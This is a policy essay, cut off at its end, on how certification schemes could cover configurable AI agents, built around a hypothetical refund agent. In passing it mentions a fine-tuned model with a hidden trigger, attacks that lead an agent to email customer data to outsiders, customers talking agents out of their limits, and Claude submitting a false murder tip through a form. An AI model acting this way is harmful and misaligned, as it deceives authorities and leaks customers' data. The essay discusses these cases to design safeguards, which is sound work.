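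This works only if no configuration inside the envelope is worse than the ones at its limits. Refund size meets this condition, because software that rejects any refund above $50 also rejects any refund above $100. Outgoing messages do too, because if none of the permitted tools can send anything to outsiders, no selection of those tools can either.

The agent's judgement doesn't follow any such order. Taking away a tool might make that judgement worse, because an agent that can't look up purchases may have to take the customer's word for what they bought. System prompts are harder still, since it makes little sense to describe one prompt as lying between two others. The prompt mattered a lot in the guardrail tests by Jawad and colleagues, so a laboratory that tried two or three prompts could easily miss a bad one. Fine-tuning can even look safe at both ends of a range and go wrong in the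 middle. For example, the model trained by Clarke and colleagues answered Michael in German only after they mixed clean lists into its training data.

A defensible envelope would therefore probably allow wide variation in limits that other software enforces, but little in anything that shapes the agent's judgement. It could let retailers choose any refund limit up to the maximum, but fix the model version and leave only a few blanks in the system prompt, such as the shop's name and the length of its returns period. An envelope could include variant B if the laboratory tested the agent with the email tool and with a $5,000 limit, which gives customers more reason to lie to the agent. To include variant C, the certification body would need a rule about which chat logs are safe to train on, which is hard to write because harmless examples can change the effect of the others.

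### How existing schemes handle settings

Security certification has long dealt with configurable products, mostly by certifying less than the whole product. Under Common Criteria, the developer writes a security target, which defines exactly what the evaluators will examine and the security requirements it must meet. Some operating system settings would violate those requirements, so the evaluated version often comes with stricter instructions than the ordinary manual. These instructions may allow one configuration, or several that don't differ in ways that matter for security, and every configuration they allow must meet the requirements. The certificate therefore covers a very narrow range of configurations, which the evaluators have reason to treat as equivalent.

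According to an evaluation report quoted in part in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, the evaluators of Cisco's FTD 7.0 firewall software did not test clustering, which joins several firewalls into one, because it was out of scope. They also evaluated the software with a number of services switched off. A company that switches them on has bought a certified product in the everyday sense, but it isn't running what the evaluators examined. CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that even a small update, such as from version 1.0 to 1.0.1, means the certificate no longer applies, although there is a process for dealing with changes.

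Common Criteria also separates the product from its surroundings, which the evaluators do not test. They may assume, for example, that users have had enough training, that nobody writes down a password, or that the product has no connection to an untrusted network. The buyer is then responsible for making these assumptions true.

Under one of these rules, if evaluators can't assess a third-party component because the evidence is unavailable, they count it as part of the product's surroundings and assume that it works as intended. The seller of a refund agent could therefore leave out the language model, since the model's developer might well refuse to provide the evidence. The certificate would cover the refund limit and the rest of the software, but the evaluators would only assume that the model's judgement is sound. The certificate could still help a retailer whose main worry is a very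 large refund, but it would mislead a retailer who thought it covered the whole agent. This is why Common Criteria warns against presenting an evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of all of it.

Under FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for cryptographic modules (hardware or software that performs encryption), a certificate lists the operating environment in which a laboratory tested the module, such as the operating system and processor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) validates modules together with Canada's cyber security agency. NIST's *Certificate #4390*, for instance, covers version 11.1 of an Apple module for Intel processors. It applies to the module only "when operated in approved mode", which means that the module offers only approved services.

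NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) lets a seller affirm that a module still works correctly outside the tested environment if the seller can move it to a compatible system without changing its source code. The seller bears full responsibility, and NIST makes no statement about whether the module works there. The module's published security policy must make this clear. A customer who modifies the module voids the validation. Two versions can share a certificate only if they match in 13 respects, including their cryptography, self-tests and user roles.

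These rules would sort the refund agent's variants quite well. Variant A would be the tested configuration. The seller could affirm variant B at its own risk, because the model is the same and only its surroundings have changed. Variant C would have no certificate, because the retailer modified the model. The seller of an encryption module has good grounds for affirming an untested configuration, since the same code should turn the same message and key into the same scrambled text on any compatible computer. But the seller of an agent couldn't be nearly as confident about how the agent will use an email tool it has never had before.

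A cryptographic module can be a complete product or a component of a larger one. NIST's *Validated Modules* tells buyers of a larger product to ask the seller for a signed letter stating that the product contains a validated module, that the module provides all the product's encryption, and which certificate it has. Buyers can then compare the module's version and operating environment with those on the certificate. UL has a similar arrangement, called component recognition, for parts such as switches and power supplies that other manufacturers build into finished products. A recognised part has its own mark, and the finished product needs a separate assessment before it can carry the ordinary UL mark.

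A retailer could ask for a similar letter about an agent. The letter would have to confirm that the certified model makes all the agent's decisions, because the seller might send simple requests to a cheaper model. Component certification also requires that the component stay identifiable inside the product. Wang and colleagues argue that once someone fine-tunes a model, adapts it or builds it into a larger application, nobody can cleanly separate the original parts to work out who is responsible for what. This seems right for fine-tuning, but it may be too strong for a model with fixed weights that the agent reaches through an interface, because an investigator could record the inputs and run them again.

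### The Grenfell Tower cladding

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread quickly mainly because of the cladding panels on the outside walls. The panels' certificate covered two forms of the product that performed very differently in fire tests. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), part of the public inquiry's final report, describes how the manufacturer obtained that certificate.

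The manufacturer, Arconic, sold Reynobond 55 PE as flat panels with a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Other firms cut the panels and either riveted them to a frame or folded them into cassettes, which hang on hidden rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms for Arconic. The riveted panel appeared to reach class B on the European fire scale, though the inquiry thinks even this test was probably unrepresentative, partly because an Arconic manager later wrote of "arranging" the system to pass. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was releasing more than 400 kilowatts of heat.

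Arconic gave the riveted result to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), the certification body, but withheld the cassette result, although its contract required it to disclose its test data. The inquiry found that this was deliberate and dishonest. In January 2008 the BBA issued a certificate that covered riveted and cassette panels without distinction. Six years later, Arconic sent the certificate to the firm that would install cassette cladding on Grenfell Tower.

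The BBA could have avoided this mistake without knowing about the failed test, because the French laboratory's report stated that the class B result applied only to the riveted form. The project manager told the inquiry that the BBA generally approved products instead of whole systems because it had more control over their quality. He considered the method of fixing irrelevant, since he was assessing the panel as it left the factory. Moore-Bick and colleagues call this approach "fundamentally unsound". Nobody uses the panel in that state, and laboratories can't run the European test on it until it has been prepared for rivets or made into a cassette.

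The certificate went beyond its evidence in other ways. It stated that the panels could be regarded as having a "Class 0" surface, a British fire rating, but the only British test results it cited were for a version with a fire-retardant core. The BBA considered that the certificate covered only three combinations of colour and finish, but Arconic used it to sell panels in many others, including the silver chosen for Grenfell. Two fixings, two cores and three finishes make 12 kinds of panel, and the certificate cited fire tests on at most three of them.

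The inquiry also examined certificates for two brands of insulation, Celotex RS5000 and Kingspan K15. It concluded that the testing and marketing of K15 had created conditions that encouraged unethical practices in the supply of insulation for tall buildings.

Dishonesty caused much of the harm, and no wording of the scope can stop a client from hiding a test. But a narrower scope would have made hiding the test less useful. If the certificate had covered only riveted panels, Arconic would have had no certificate to offer a firm that wanted cassettes, at least until it produced a test that the cassettes had passed.

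Like a flat panel, an AI model reaches its users only after someone has built it into something else. Certification bodies might still be tempted to take the BBA's approach and certify the bare model, because it has one developer and fixed weights, while deployments are numerous and keep changing.

### The case for certifying models anyway

Some properties may depend so heavily on the model that the deployment hardly matters. If a model knows enough to help someone make a biological weapon, a retailer's system prompt doesn't remove that knowledge. A thief who steals the weights from the developer gets the same file however retailers have configured their agents. Certifying these properties once, at the developer, would spare thousands of deployers from repeating difficult tests that few of them could run well.

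Wang and colleagues generally consider the model a poor target for regulation, but they make an exception for risks like these. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties if rules about its uses are impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. One of their examples is catastrophic harm, where it may be too late to act once the damage appears. Their argument is about law, but it applies about as well to certificates.

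The main objection is that deployers can change a model's capabilities too. A model that can't attack a computer network from a chat window might manage it with a web browser and the ability to run code, and fine-tuning can add knowledge the developer left out. Wang and colleagues point to large gains in performance from simple changes in how people adapt a model, which is one reason they distrust fixed technical thresholds.

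This objection is more damaging to negative results than to positive ones, and a safety certificate would usually rest on a negative result. If a laboratory finds that a model can plan a cyberattack, adding tools is unlikely to change that, because the model can ignore them. But if the laboratory finds that the model can't plan one, a single new tool may make that result wrong.

A laboratory can partly solve this by giving the model the best available tools and fine-tuning it for the dangerous task before testing it. Like testing an envelope at its limits, this works better for capabilities than for judgement, because extra tools rarely make a model less capable. The result would hold until someone built better tools or trained the model harder than the laboratory had, so it would be more convincing for a model whose developer controls all access than for one that anyone can download and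 train.

Even an accurate result would cover only part of the danger. Wang and colleagues trace the steps from a malicious idea to a biological attack, and several of the later steps need materials and laboratory equipment that a model can't supply.

The security of the weights raises fewer problems, but it depends on the developer's computers, staff and procedures rather than on the model itself, so the certification body would mostly be assessing an organisation. If a deployer runs its own copy, the body would have to assess the deployer's security as well. Theft is no longer a concern if the developer has already published the weights.

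A retailer could have good certificates for both properties and still not know whether its refund agent is under control. In its response to a Financial Stability Board consultation on how financial institutions should adopt AI, AIUC argues that an assessment limited to the underlying foundation model (another term for a general-purpose model) "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". AIUC accepts that certificates for a model's provider can help a bank check its suppliers, but wants the bank to assess its own configured system as well.

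AIUC discloses a commercial interest in the use of outside assessors. It develops AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, and issues the certificates. The industry would need far fewer assessments if model certificates were enough than if every bank had to assess each important agent. However, AIUC says that a bank's own staff could do the work if they are competent and independent of the developers, and it warns that relying on a few assessors could spread false confidence. Its central claim holds even if readers don't trust AIUC, because Variants A and B contain the same model, and no test of that model alone could show a retailer which variant limits refunds to $100.

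## Conditions of use attached to a certificate

A certificate for the refund agent holds only while the agent stays within the limits that the laboratory assumed. The certification body doesn't control the settings, so it writes those limits into the certificate as conditions of use. The integrator, who builds the certified part into a larger product or installs it, is then responsible for meeting them. Electrical and car engineers already work this way, and some of their clauses are much more effective than others.

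### How duties travel with a part

UL calls the conditions on a recognised component Conditions of Acceptability. UL (2019) sets them out for a series of TDK-Lambda power converters, which other manufacturers build into their equipment. One condition is that a "15 A external fuse is to be provided in the end product". The finished equipment must also enclose the converter to contain fire and prevent electric shock, and the heating test must be done in that equipment, because the converter's temperature depends on airflow and UL couldn't know how much air someone else's equipment would supply. The report includes readings from earlier testing that UL accepted. With a 48-volt input, one small transformer reached 71.8°C in normal operation and 107.6°C without forced air.

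The designer of the finished equipment has to read these conditions. UL lets TDK-Lambda reproduce the relevant pages of the report, and UL Solutions' *The UL Component Recognition Classification* directs designers to an online database that lists the conditions for each component. UL allows the converter only in complete equipment where UL has judged the combination. According to the guide, using a component outside its conditions can void the certification.

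Some conditions defer part of the testing until the finished product is assessed. UL's *Engineering Conditions of Acceptability* for a range of mains power supplies covers a model that charges lead-acid batteries. Users could connect the battery the wrong way round, and UL left the question of whether the design prevents this to the assessment of the finished product.

The EU's ATEX directive and the international IECEx scheme cover equipment for places with explosive gas or dust. Under both, an X at the end of a certificate number means that specific conditions of use apply. Electropedia's *X, &lt;explosive atmospheres&gt;* (2020), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, explains that the X points to essential information about installation, use and maintenance. UL International Demko's *EU-Type Examination Certificate* for a swivelling camera has such an X and lists four conditions, including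 that the unit "can be only installed in standard or inverted position".

The camera's installer has to read that clause, and any check that it was followed happens on site. IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2024), the standard for installing such equipment, covers both specific conditions of use and the initial inspection. UL International Demko's certificate covers only the camera's design and construction, and Demko has set up no surveillance of the camera. A camera mounted sideways is outside its certificate in a place where a spark could cause an explosion. If the site inspection misses the mistake, probably nobody else will catch it.

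Carmakers' suppliers often develop a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier records what it assumes about the vehicle as "assumptions of use". The American chip maker Microchip, for example, assumes in its *System-level Software Safety Requirements* that the integrator's software will monitor the chip's status registers, act on any fault and return to a safe state. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* makes the integrator responsible for fulfilling and verifying these assumptions.

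If an integrator can't fulfil an assumption, Microchip's safety manual allows it to use an alternative that works about as well or show that the issue is irrelevant to the application. Failing that, the integrator must estimate how much the failure rate rises. If it does none of these things, the failure analysis supplied with the chip is no longer valid.

The same options would be useful for AI agents, but the last one requires a good understanding of how the part fails. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that the standard assumes a fully specified component, and that machine-learned components violate this assumption. An engineer can estimate how a missing check affects a chip's failure rate, but nobody can yet calculate how a new system prompt affects an agent's, so the retailer would have to test the agent again.

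### What makes a condition work

The integrator has to be able to know a condition and meet it, and somebody has to be able to verify that the integrator did. The fuse requirement qualifies because the designer can look it up, buy a 15-amp fuse, and show the fuse to UL.

Users have a harder time learning the conditions on a certified part when it is built into another product. IECEx (2024) covers a range of enclosures, made by Cortem, that can contain heaters, switches and other certified parts. Cortem must give the end user the certificate and manual for every part inside. Otherwise, the person who wires up the enclosure might never learn of a condition on a heater. Similarly, a retailer that buys a refund agent learns the conditions on the underlying model only if the agent's seller passes them on.

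Whether an integrator can meet a condition depends on what it controls. A designer can add a fuse but can't promise that the power company will never change the voltage. For carmakers, the problem is often expertise. Guo (2021), in *Renesas Functional Safety Support for Automotive (3)*, warns that checking all the assumptions behind a piece of software can take customers a long time and may require them to understand well how the software works. Guo's employer sells such software and offers support with it, but the warning seems fair. Most retailers know less about language models than carmakers know about chips.

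A condition of use is well worded if an inspector can verify that it has been met. The Cortem certificate requires each unit's insulation to be tested after wiring, for 60 seconds at a voltage set by a formula, without any flashover or breakdown. Two inspectors would agree on the result. But the camera's certificate includes the condition that "Care shall be taken to prevent accumulation of electrostatic charges". It refers to the installation instructions, which may be more precise, but an inspector with only the certificate couldn't tell how much care is enough.

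An inspector can check a fuse once, and it will usually still be there a year later. But the Cortem certificate also forbids separating certain fibre-optic connectors while they are energised if an explosive atmosphere may be present, and no inspection can establish that nobody will ever do this. Most conditions on an AI agent are like the connector rule, because the retailer can change a setting the day after an inspection.

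### Six clauses for an AI agent

| Clause | Can the retailer know and meet it? | Can someone verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned model version | Yes, as long as the developer keeps offering that version | Fully for the retailer's own copy, partly for a model on the developer's servers |
| Approved tool list | Yes | Yes, from the settings and records of tool use |
| Refund limit of $100 | Yes | Yes, by attempting a refund of $101 |
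| No fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, with access to the weights or the developer's records |
| Human approval step | Yes, if the clause names the actions that need approval | The click, yes; the attention behind it, only by testing staff |
| "Do not use for medical advice" | Only in part, because customers choose what to ask | Only by reading conversations and judging each one |

A condition that the retailer keep using the same model version is easy to check if the retailer runs its own copy, because an inspector can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one on the certificate. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the retailer's records show only the name of the version it requested. The certification body could send the same few hundred test messages every month and compare the answers, but it might miss a small update. The developer can also retire the version, which makes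 the condition impossible for the retailer to meet.

A tool list for an agent should name the permitted combinations, or leave out any tool that can send information to outsiders. Cortem's certificate lists 25 entries for parts that the manufacturer may fit in any mixture and quantity, provided the total heat stays within the limit for that size of enclosure. This works because heat adds up. The risk from tools can't be totalled in the same way, because some attacks, such as the one that emails a customer's address to a stranger, need three tools at once. Even Cortem's list has exceptions for particular parts, such as heaters that may go only in metal enclosures.

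The ban on fine-tuning works better than a rule that allows fine-tuning on harmless data, because inspecting the examples isn't enough to show that they are harmless. A complete ban is stricter than many retailers need, but an inspector can check whether they have complied with it.

It is hard to judge from a record of human approvals how carefully each request was checked. An employee who has to approve 400 refunds in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, and may soon approve them without reading. To test for this, the retailer could plant wrong requests among the real ones. If the employee rejects all 59 planted requests, the usual calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such requests would get through. The clause should require human approval and also set a target for this test. AIUC's worked example of a refund agent sensibly makes human approval an optional addition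 to limits on tools and amounts.

"Do not use for medical advice" is the weakest of the six conditions. Suppose the retailer sells vitamins, and a customer who wants to return some tablets because they caused dizziness asks whether to stop taking them. The retailer never meant to offer medical advice, but the agent has to respond. A better condition would require the agent to pass any message about symptoms to a member of staff, and the laboratory would test the agent with 300 such messages. If the agent passed on every one, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1%, assuming the messages resemble what customers write.

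### Software, contracts and instructions

Payment software can enforce the refund limit. The agent's software can enforce the tool list, hold back a refund until an employee approves it, and request only one version of the model. Fine-tuning is harder to block. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse to offer fine-tuning, but only a contract restricts a retailer that has its own copy. The ban on medical advice depends on the retailer's promise and on instructions to the model.

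A limit written in the system prompt, such as "Never refund more than $100", is an instruction that the model might misinterpret or a customer might persuade it to ignore. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests a stronger arrangement, in which engineers define a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours and the machine-learning component can choose only from those.

Lists of permitted actions are also safer than lists of forbidden ones. A list of permitted actions would have excluded the form that Claude used to submit its false murder tip, even if nobody had thought to forbid forms.

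However, software enforces a condition only against people who can't change the software. If the retailer can raise the limit to $5,000 on a settings page, the $100 limit restrains the agent, but for the retailer it is still a promise, though one that is easy to check. The agent's seller could lock the setting, or the software could report every change to the certification body. AIUC recommends keeping records of each tool call, its result, the permissions used and any human approval or override. Such records would make a breach much harder to hide, though they wouldn't prevent one.

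Limits can also depend on each other, which makes a certificate less rigid. For the strictest temperature class, each housing of the swivelling camera may give off up to 12 watts when the surrounding air is at 50°C, 8.2 watts at 60°C and 2.5 watts at 70°C. A certificate for the refund agent could similarly allow refunds of up to $100 without staff approval and up to $5,000 with it. The laboratory would have to test both arrangements, including whether staff catch wrong requests for large refunds.

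### Usage policies and downloadable models

Companies that sell access to models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish usage policies and developer terms that their business customers must accept. Like conditions of use, these terms place duties on the customer, who may lose access by ignoring them. But they mainly restrict purposes, such as fraud or writing malicious software, whereas a condition of use describes the state in which a test result holds. A retailer could run variant B without breaking a ban on fraud or malware. The model's developer might not know about the new refund limit, because it is set in the retailer's payment software.

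The developer also uses its policies to tell customers what it will allow, and it decides for itself whether a customer has broken them. The conditions on the power converter, by contrast, help a designer build safe equipment, and UL checks the result. A developer could turn some of its terms into conditions of this kind by stating, for instance, which tools and safeguards were switched on during its safety tests.

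Developers who run a model on their own servers have one advantage over makers of electrical parts. They receive every request, so they can look for misuse and close an account, while a parts maker such as TDK-Lambda can't tell whether somebody left out the fuse.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the supplier can't see what people ask it, stop them fine-tuning it, or withdraw a copy. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the supplier will learn of a breach only if someone reports it or the results become public. Whoever downloads the model can also leave out any safeguard that runs outside the weights.

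Some conditions are still easier to meet or check. Because the deployer has the file, nobody can replace the model without the deployer's knowledge or retire it at short notice. An inspector with access to the deployer's computers can verify the exact version and rule out fine-tuning by checking a single fingerprint. A certification body would therefore do better to contract with the deployer, or with a company that runs the agent, than with the model's supplier.

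The supplier could still get a certificate for the model as a component. In the explosive-atmospheres schemes, according to the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, a U after the certificate number marks a component that needs further evaluation before use. A similar mark would suit an open-weight model well, because buyers could see that the certificate doesn't cover the finished product and that they need another assessment. It wouldn't stop people who download the model to commit fraud, since they don't want a certificate.

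### Can a certificate have too many conditions?

A certification body can make almost any certificate true by adding conditions. It could certify that the refund agent makes no wrong refunds provided that customers tell the truth, order records contain no mistakes and an attentive employee checks every decision. Each condition excludes a way the agent could fail, and eventually no real shop meets all the conditions.

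Engineers would reply that narrow certificates are normal. Of the 25 entries for parts in Cortem's certificate, 17 have certificate numbers ending in X, seven have numbers ending in U, and one, a thermostat, has neither. The certificate for the enclosures themselves has 14 conditions of manufacture and 14 conditions of use. Companies still buy the enclosures, presumably because an electrician can meet the conditions and the box still serves its purpose.

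This is a good reply to the complaint that conditions are a sign of a bad product, but it doesn't show that any particular set of conditions is reasonable. Each added condition also makes it less likely that a retailer will meet them all. If each retailer has a 95% chance of meeting each of 14 conditions, and the chances are independent, only about 49% of retailers will meet all of them. In practice, careful retailers would probably meet nearly all the conditions and careless ones would miss several, so the true share would be higher, but a certification body ought to measure it.

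An exclusion is too broad if ordinary use can trigger it without anyone making a decision. A certificate can exclude fine-tuning because a retailer knows when it fine-tunes a model. But the retailer doesn't know when a customer is lying, and an agent that pays out money will encounter lies every day. The laboratory therefore has to test how the model handles them, just as it tests a kettle for abnormal operation.

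An exclusion that covers a buyer's decision can also go too far if most buyers make that decision. If 90 out of 100 retailers connect the agent to email so that it can confirm refunds, a certificate that forbids email covers only the other ten. The certification body could examine a random sample of deployed agents and publish the share that meets every condition. If that share is below about half, advertising the product as certified would be misleading unless the main exclusions are named beside the mark. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, and it should be higher where a failure could injure someone.

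Buyers also need to know where the failures occur. Suppose disputed deliveries make up 1% of conversations but cause 80% of wrong refunds. The failure rate on a certificate that excludes disputes could be about one-fifth as high, but the shop would still lose the same amount of money.

### A specimen clause for variant A

A certificate for variant A might include the following conditions:

> This certificate applies to the agent only while all five of these conditions hold. (1) The agent uses the model version named in this certificate, and nobody has fine-tuned it. (2) The agent has two tools, one that reads order records and one that issues refunds, and it has no other means of acting or of sending information outside the customer's chat. (3) The payment software, which the agent cannot alter, rejects any refund above $100. (4) The system prompt matches the copy held by the certification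 body, apart from the shop's name and the length of its returns period. (5) The retailer keeps a record of every tool call and settings change for 12 months, and lets the certification body inspect these records and the current settings at any time.

Variant B breaches the refund limit and the tool restriction. It almost certainly breaches the system prompt condition too, because the agent needs instructions for using email. An inspector could find all this in a few minutes by reading the settings and trying a $101 refund.

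Variant C breaches only the ban on fine-tuning. Its tools, limit and system prompt may all match the certificate, so an inspector who tried out the agent would find nothing wrong. The breach would show up in the fingerprint of the weights or, if the model runs on the developer's servers, in the name of the version the agent requests. The clause therefore requires access to records as well as to the agent.

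The clause doesn't limit the number of refunds, so a certification body might want to add a cap on the daily total, provided the laboratory tested the agent with one. If the certification body's client is the company that sold the agent, that company has to put the same conditions, including the right of inspection, into its contract with every retailer.

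## What happens to the certificate when the system changes

If the retailer moves variant A of its refund agent to a newer model, the certificate stops applying because it names one model version. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the client to report such a change, and the certification body then judges its effect. The body can keep the certificate unchanged if the change falls within the scope, or extend it to the new version after further work. It can also suspend the certificate until it has the evidence it needs, or withdraw it if the new version fails.

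Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be slow and expensive. Regulators in IT security, aviation and medicine have each found a way to avoid it.

### Minor and major changes

Common Criteria, the security standard, has a process called assurance continuity. It extends a certificate to an updated product without a completely new certification, according to *Assurance Continuity* (2025) from CSEC, Sweden's certification body for IT security. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) details the steps for two routes, maintenance and re-evaluation. A newer edition replaced that document in 2024, but the Swedish scheme still offers both routes.

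The developer lists what has changed since certification, works out which evidence the changes affect, and reruns its own tests. It sends this analysis to the authority that issued the certificate. If the authority agrees that the changes are minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's public listing, usually without independent testing. If the changes are major, an independent evaluator examines the new version, reusing earlier results for the parts that haven't changed, and the authority issues a new certificate.

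The size of a change doesn't determine whether it counts as minor or major. CCDB points out that a change to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on the evidence for its security, while a widespread change may have none. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, therefore asks developers who use maintenance repeatedly to compare each new version with both the originally certified version and the previous one. The same rule would suit system prompts, because 25 edits that each look harmless could together produce a very different agent.

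For the refund agent, a new model version would be a major change because it could affect every decision. Adding an email tool would also be major because the evaluators never examined that function. Fine-tuning by a customer would be major too, but the customer couldn't easily start the process because the developer prepares the analysis. A prompt edit could be major or minor. Correcting a spelling mistake is probably minor, but even small edits can change a language model's behavior, so the developer would have to run a standard set of conversations after each edit instead of judging its effect by reading it.

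The scheme has two weaknesses that would matter more for AI. CCDB assumes that authorities have "an appropriate level of trust in the developer", and the BBA trusted Arconic too. CCDB also considers it likely that a change to software outside the certified product is minor if the interface stays the same. A seller that left the language model out of the certificate's scope might therefore replace the model and keep the certificate without an independent test of the new model.

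### Changes by someone other than the maker

An aircraft's type certificate approves its design. eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, part of the American aviation rules, requires anyone who makes a major change to that design without holding the original certificate to apply to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a supplemental one, unless the change is so great that the aircraft needs a new type certificate. The applicant must show that the altered aircraft, not just the new part, meets the applicable requirements. The supplemental certificate consists of the original certificate and the FAA's approval of the change. Its holder can give others written permission to make the same alteration.

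This would suit AI agents, since so many changes come from people other than the developer. A company that sells email connectors could have one approved for use with the refund agent, then license it to hundreds of retailers. A supplier that fine-tuned a model for many shops could do the same, because the shops would all use the same weights. But the retailer behind variant C, which trains on its own chat logs, would need its own supplement. Fine-tuning can affect unrelated behaviour, so showing that the altered agent still meets the standard would take nearly as much work as a full assessment.

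Supplements would be too slow for routine prompt edits. A new model version would cause a bigger problem because each supplement depends on the original certificate. When a developer retires a model, every supplier with a supplement for that model would have to start again. The certification body would also have to decide which supplements a retailer may combine, because combining individually safe tools can be dangerous.

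### Changes approved in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a third approach, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer applying to sell a medical device can include a plan that describes how it intends to modify the device later. According to FDA, once it has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. FDA's guidance on these plans covers both automatic and manual updates to AI models.

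FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them. The impact assessment covers their benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) summarises a related draft for all devices, under which the manufacturer must give a reason for each modification and set the pass criteria in advance.

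A plan for variant A might include new wording in the returns section of the system prompt, a read-only tool for tracking parcels, and a move to the next version of the model. The protocol might require 6,000 fresh test conversations with no wrong refunds, and a check that the payment software still rejects a $101 refund. The impact assessment would consider, for example, what happens if the agent misreads a courier's status message. If the agent passed, the changes would go live and the certificate would continue. Otherwise the retailer would keep the old version of the agent.

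The prompt edits and the parcel tool fit this approach well. The new model fits less well, because a device maker that retrains its own model knows what it is changing, while the retailer would be planning for a model that nobody has described yet. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* reports that one of FDA's tests for a proposed change is whether it is specific enough. A change described as "whatever the developer releases next" would probably fail that test. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says new patient populations are also unsuitable for a plan, which suggests that a retailer couldn't use one to start serving a very different group of customers.

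Retraining is a central use of these plans, but they assume the manufacturer does it. If a customer fine-tunes the agent, the seller would have to run the protocol itself or require the customer to run it by contract. Even then, the tests could miss a behaviour that appears only with a rare trigger, like the German answers to Michael.

Repeated testing also makes a plan weaker than it looks, because each bad update is another chance for one to pass by luck. If 20 bad updates each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter as attempts accumulate. It should also require new test conversations each time, since a seller that reused the old ones would gradually fit its prompt to them.

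| Change | Minor or major? (Common Criteria) | Supplemental certificate | Plan approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Major | Poor fit, because existing supplements lose their basis | Possible with a demanding test, but hard to describe beforehand |
| Edited system prompt | Minor if tests show no effect | Too slow | Good fit for edits of a described kind |
| Added tool | Major | Good fit for a tool that many retailers use | Good fit for a tool named in the plan |
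| Fine-tuning by a customer | Major, and the customer depends on the developer to apply | Possible, but nearly as much work as a full assessment | Only if the plan's holder controls the training and tests |

### Which changes should trigger a reassessment

The certification body also has to tell its clients which changes to report. AIUC, the company that certifies AI agents, proposes a definition of "material change" for financial institutions, which has a rough counterpart in the EU's "substantial modification". A change is material if it could reasonably alter the system's risk or importance, the effectiveness of a control, the approved operating envelope, or an earlier conclusion about the system. The company's list of triggers, which it doesn't claim is complete, includes changes to:

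- the model, its version or provider, its fine-tuning or its safety settings
- system prompts, policies, guardrails, the sources it searches and the routing of requests
- data sources, rights to the data, its sensitivity, and the mix of data the system receives in use
- tools, connected systems, the ability to run code, and outside communications
- identities, credentials, permissions, transaction limits and approval thresholds
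- memory, autonomy, how far ahead the system plans, and its work with other agents
- monitoring, logging, incident response, recovery and human oversight
- hosting, the deployment environment, the supply chain and critical suppliers
- scale, geography, customers, line of business and intended use
- threats, serious incidents or near misses, worsening performance, and newly discovered capabilities.

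These triggers cover nearly every change a retailer might make to its agent, and some events the retailer doesn't cause. For example, a courier strike that fills the chat with disputed deliveries would count, because it changes the mix of data. If every trigger led to a full reassessment, few agents would keep their certificates for long.

AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment, provided the organisation can show which parts of the system the change does not affect. The organisation would identify the risks, controls, tests and approvals that the change does affect, and limit the reassessment to those. If the change takes the system outside its operating envelope, the organisation should reconsider its deployment decision before expanding the system's use.

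How much of its earlier testing the laboratory can reuse depends on the change. If the retailer raises the refund limit from $100 to $200, the laboratory can repeat the limit check and test how the agent handles larger claims, but skip the tests of the agent's language and record-keeping. If the retailer replaces the model, the laboratory can reuse its inspection of the payment software and little else, because any of the agent's judgements might have changed.

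*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes an "autonomy certificate" with a stricter rule. The certificate would state the highest level of autonomy, on a scale of five, at which an agent can operate. At the lowest level the user directs the work, and at the highest the user can only watch or switch the agent off. An outside body would issue the certificate for a particular technical specification, including the model, prompts and tools, and a particular operating environment.

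A change to either can invalidate the certificate, because it can alter how the agent deals with its user. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can manipulate a database, which creates more situations in which the agent might ask for approval. To renew the certificate, the developer would repeat the original procedure with the updated agent and evidence, though the issuer could speed this up for minor changes. Feng and colleagues don't explain how to tell which changes are minor. They propose storing the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other agents and developers can read it. If the certificate also contained a fingerprint of the configuration, software could automatically check whether it still applied.

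### When the developer changes the model

A retailer can report only the changes it knows about, and a developer that hosts the model may make others. This is more likely if the retailer requests the model by a name that always points to the latest version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that one such name, "chat-latest", received a new model on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use.

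Pinning, or requesting one fixed version, removes most of this risk. But on 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, without changing either model's name, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A refund agent that looks at photos of damaged goods might have made different decisions the next day. Although the fix was an improvement, the laboratory's results came from the version with the bug.

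Customised chatbots can lose their model even sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, including the custom versions that customers had built, on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It had released the model to developers less than four months earlier, and they could still use it through the API.

Pinned versions also expire. As of December 2026, the two companies promise the following:

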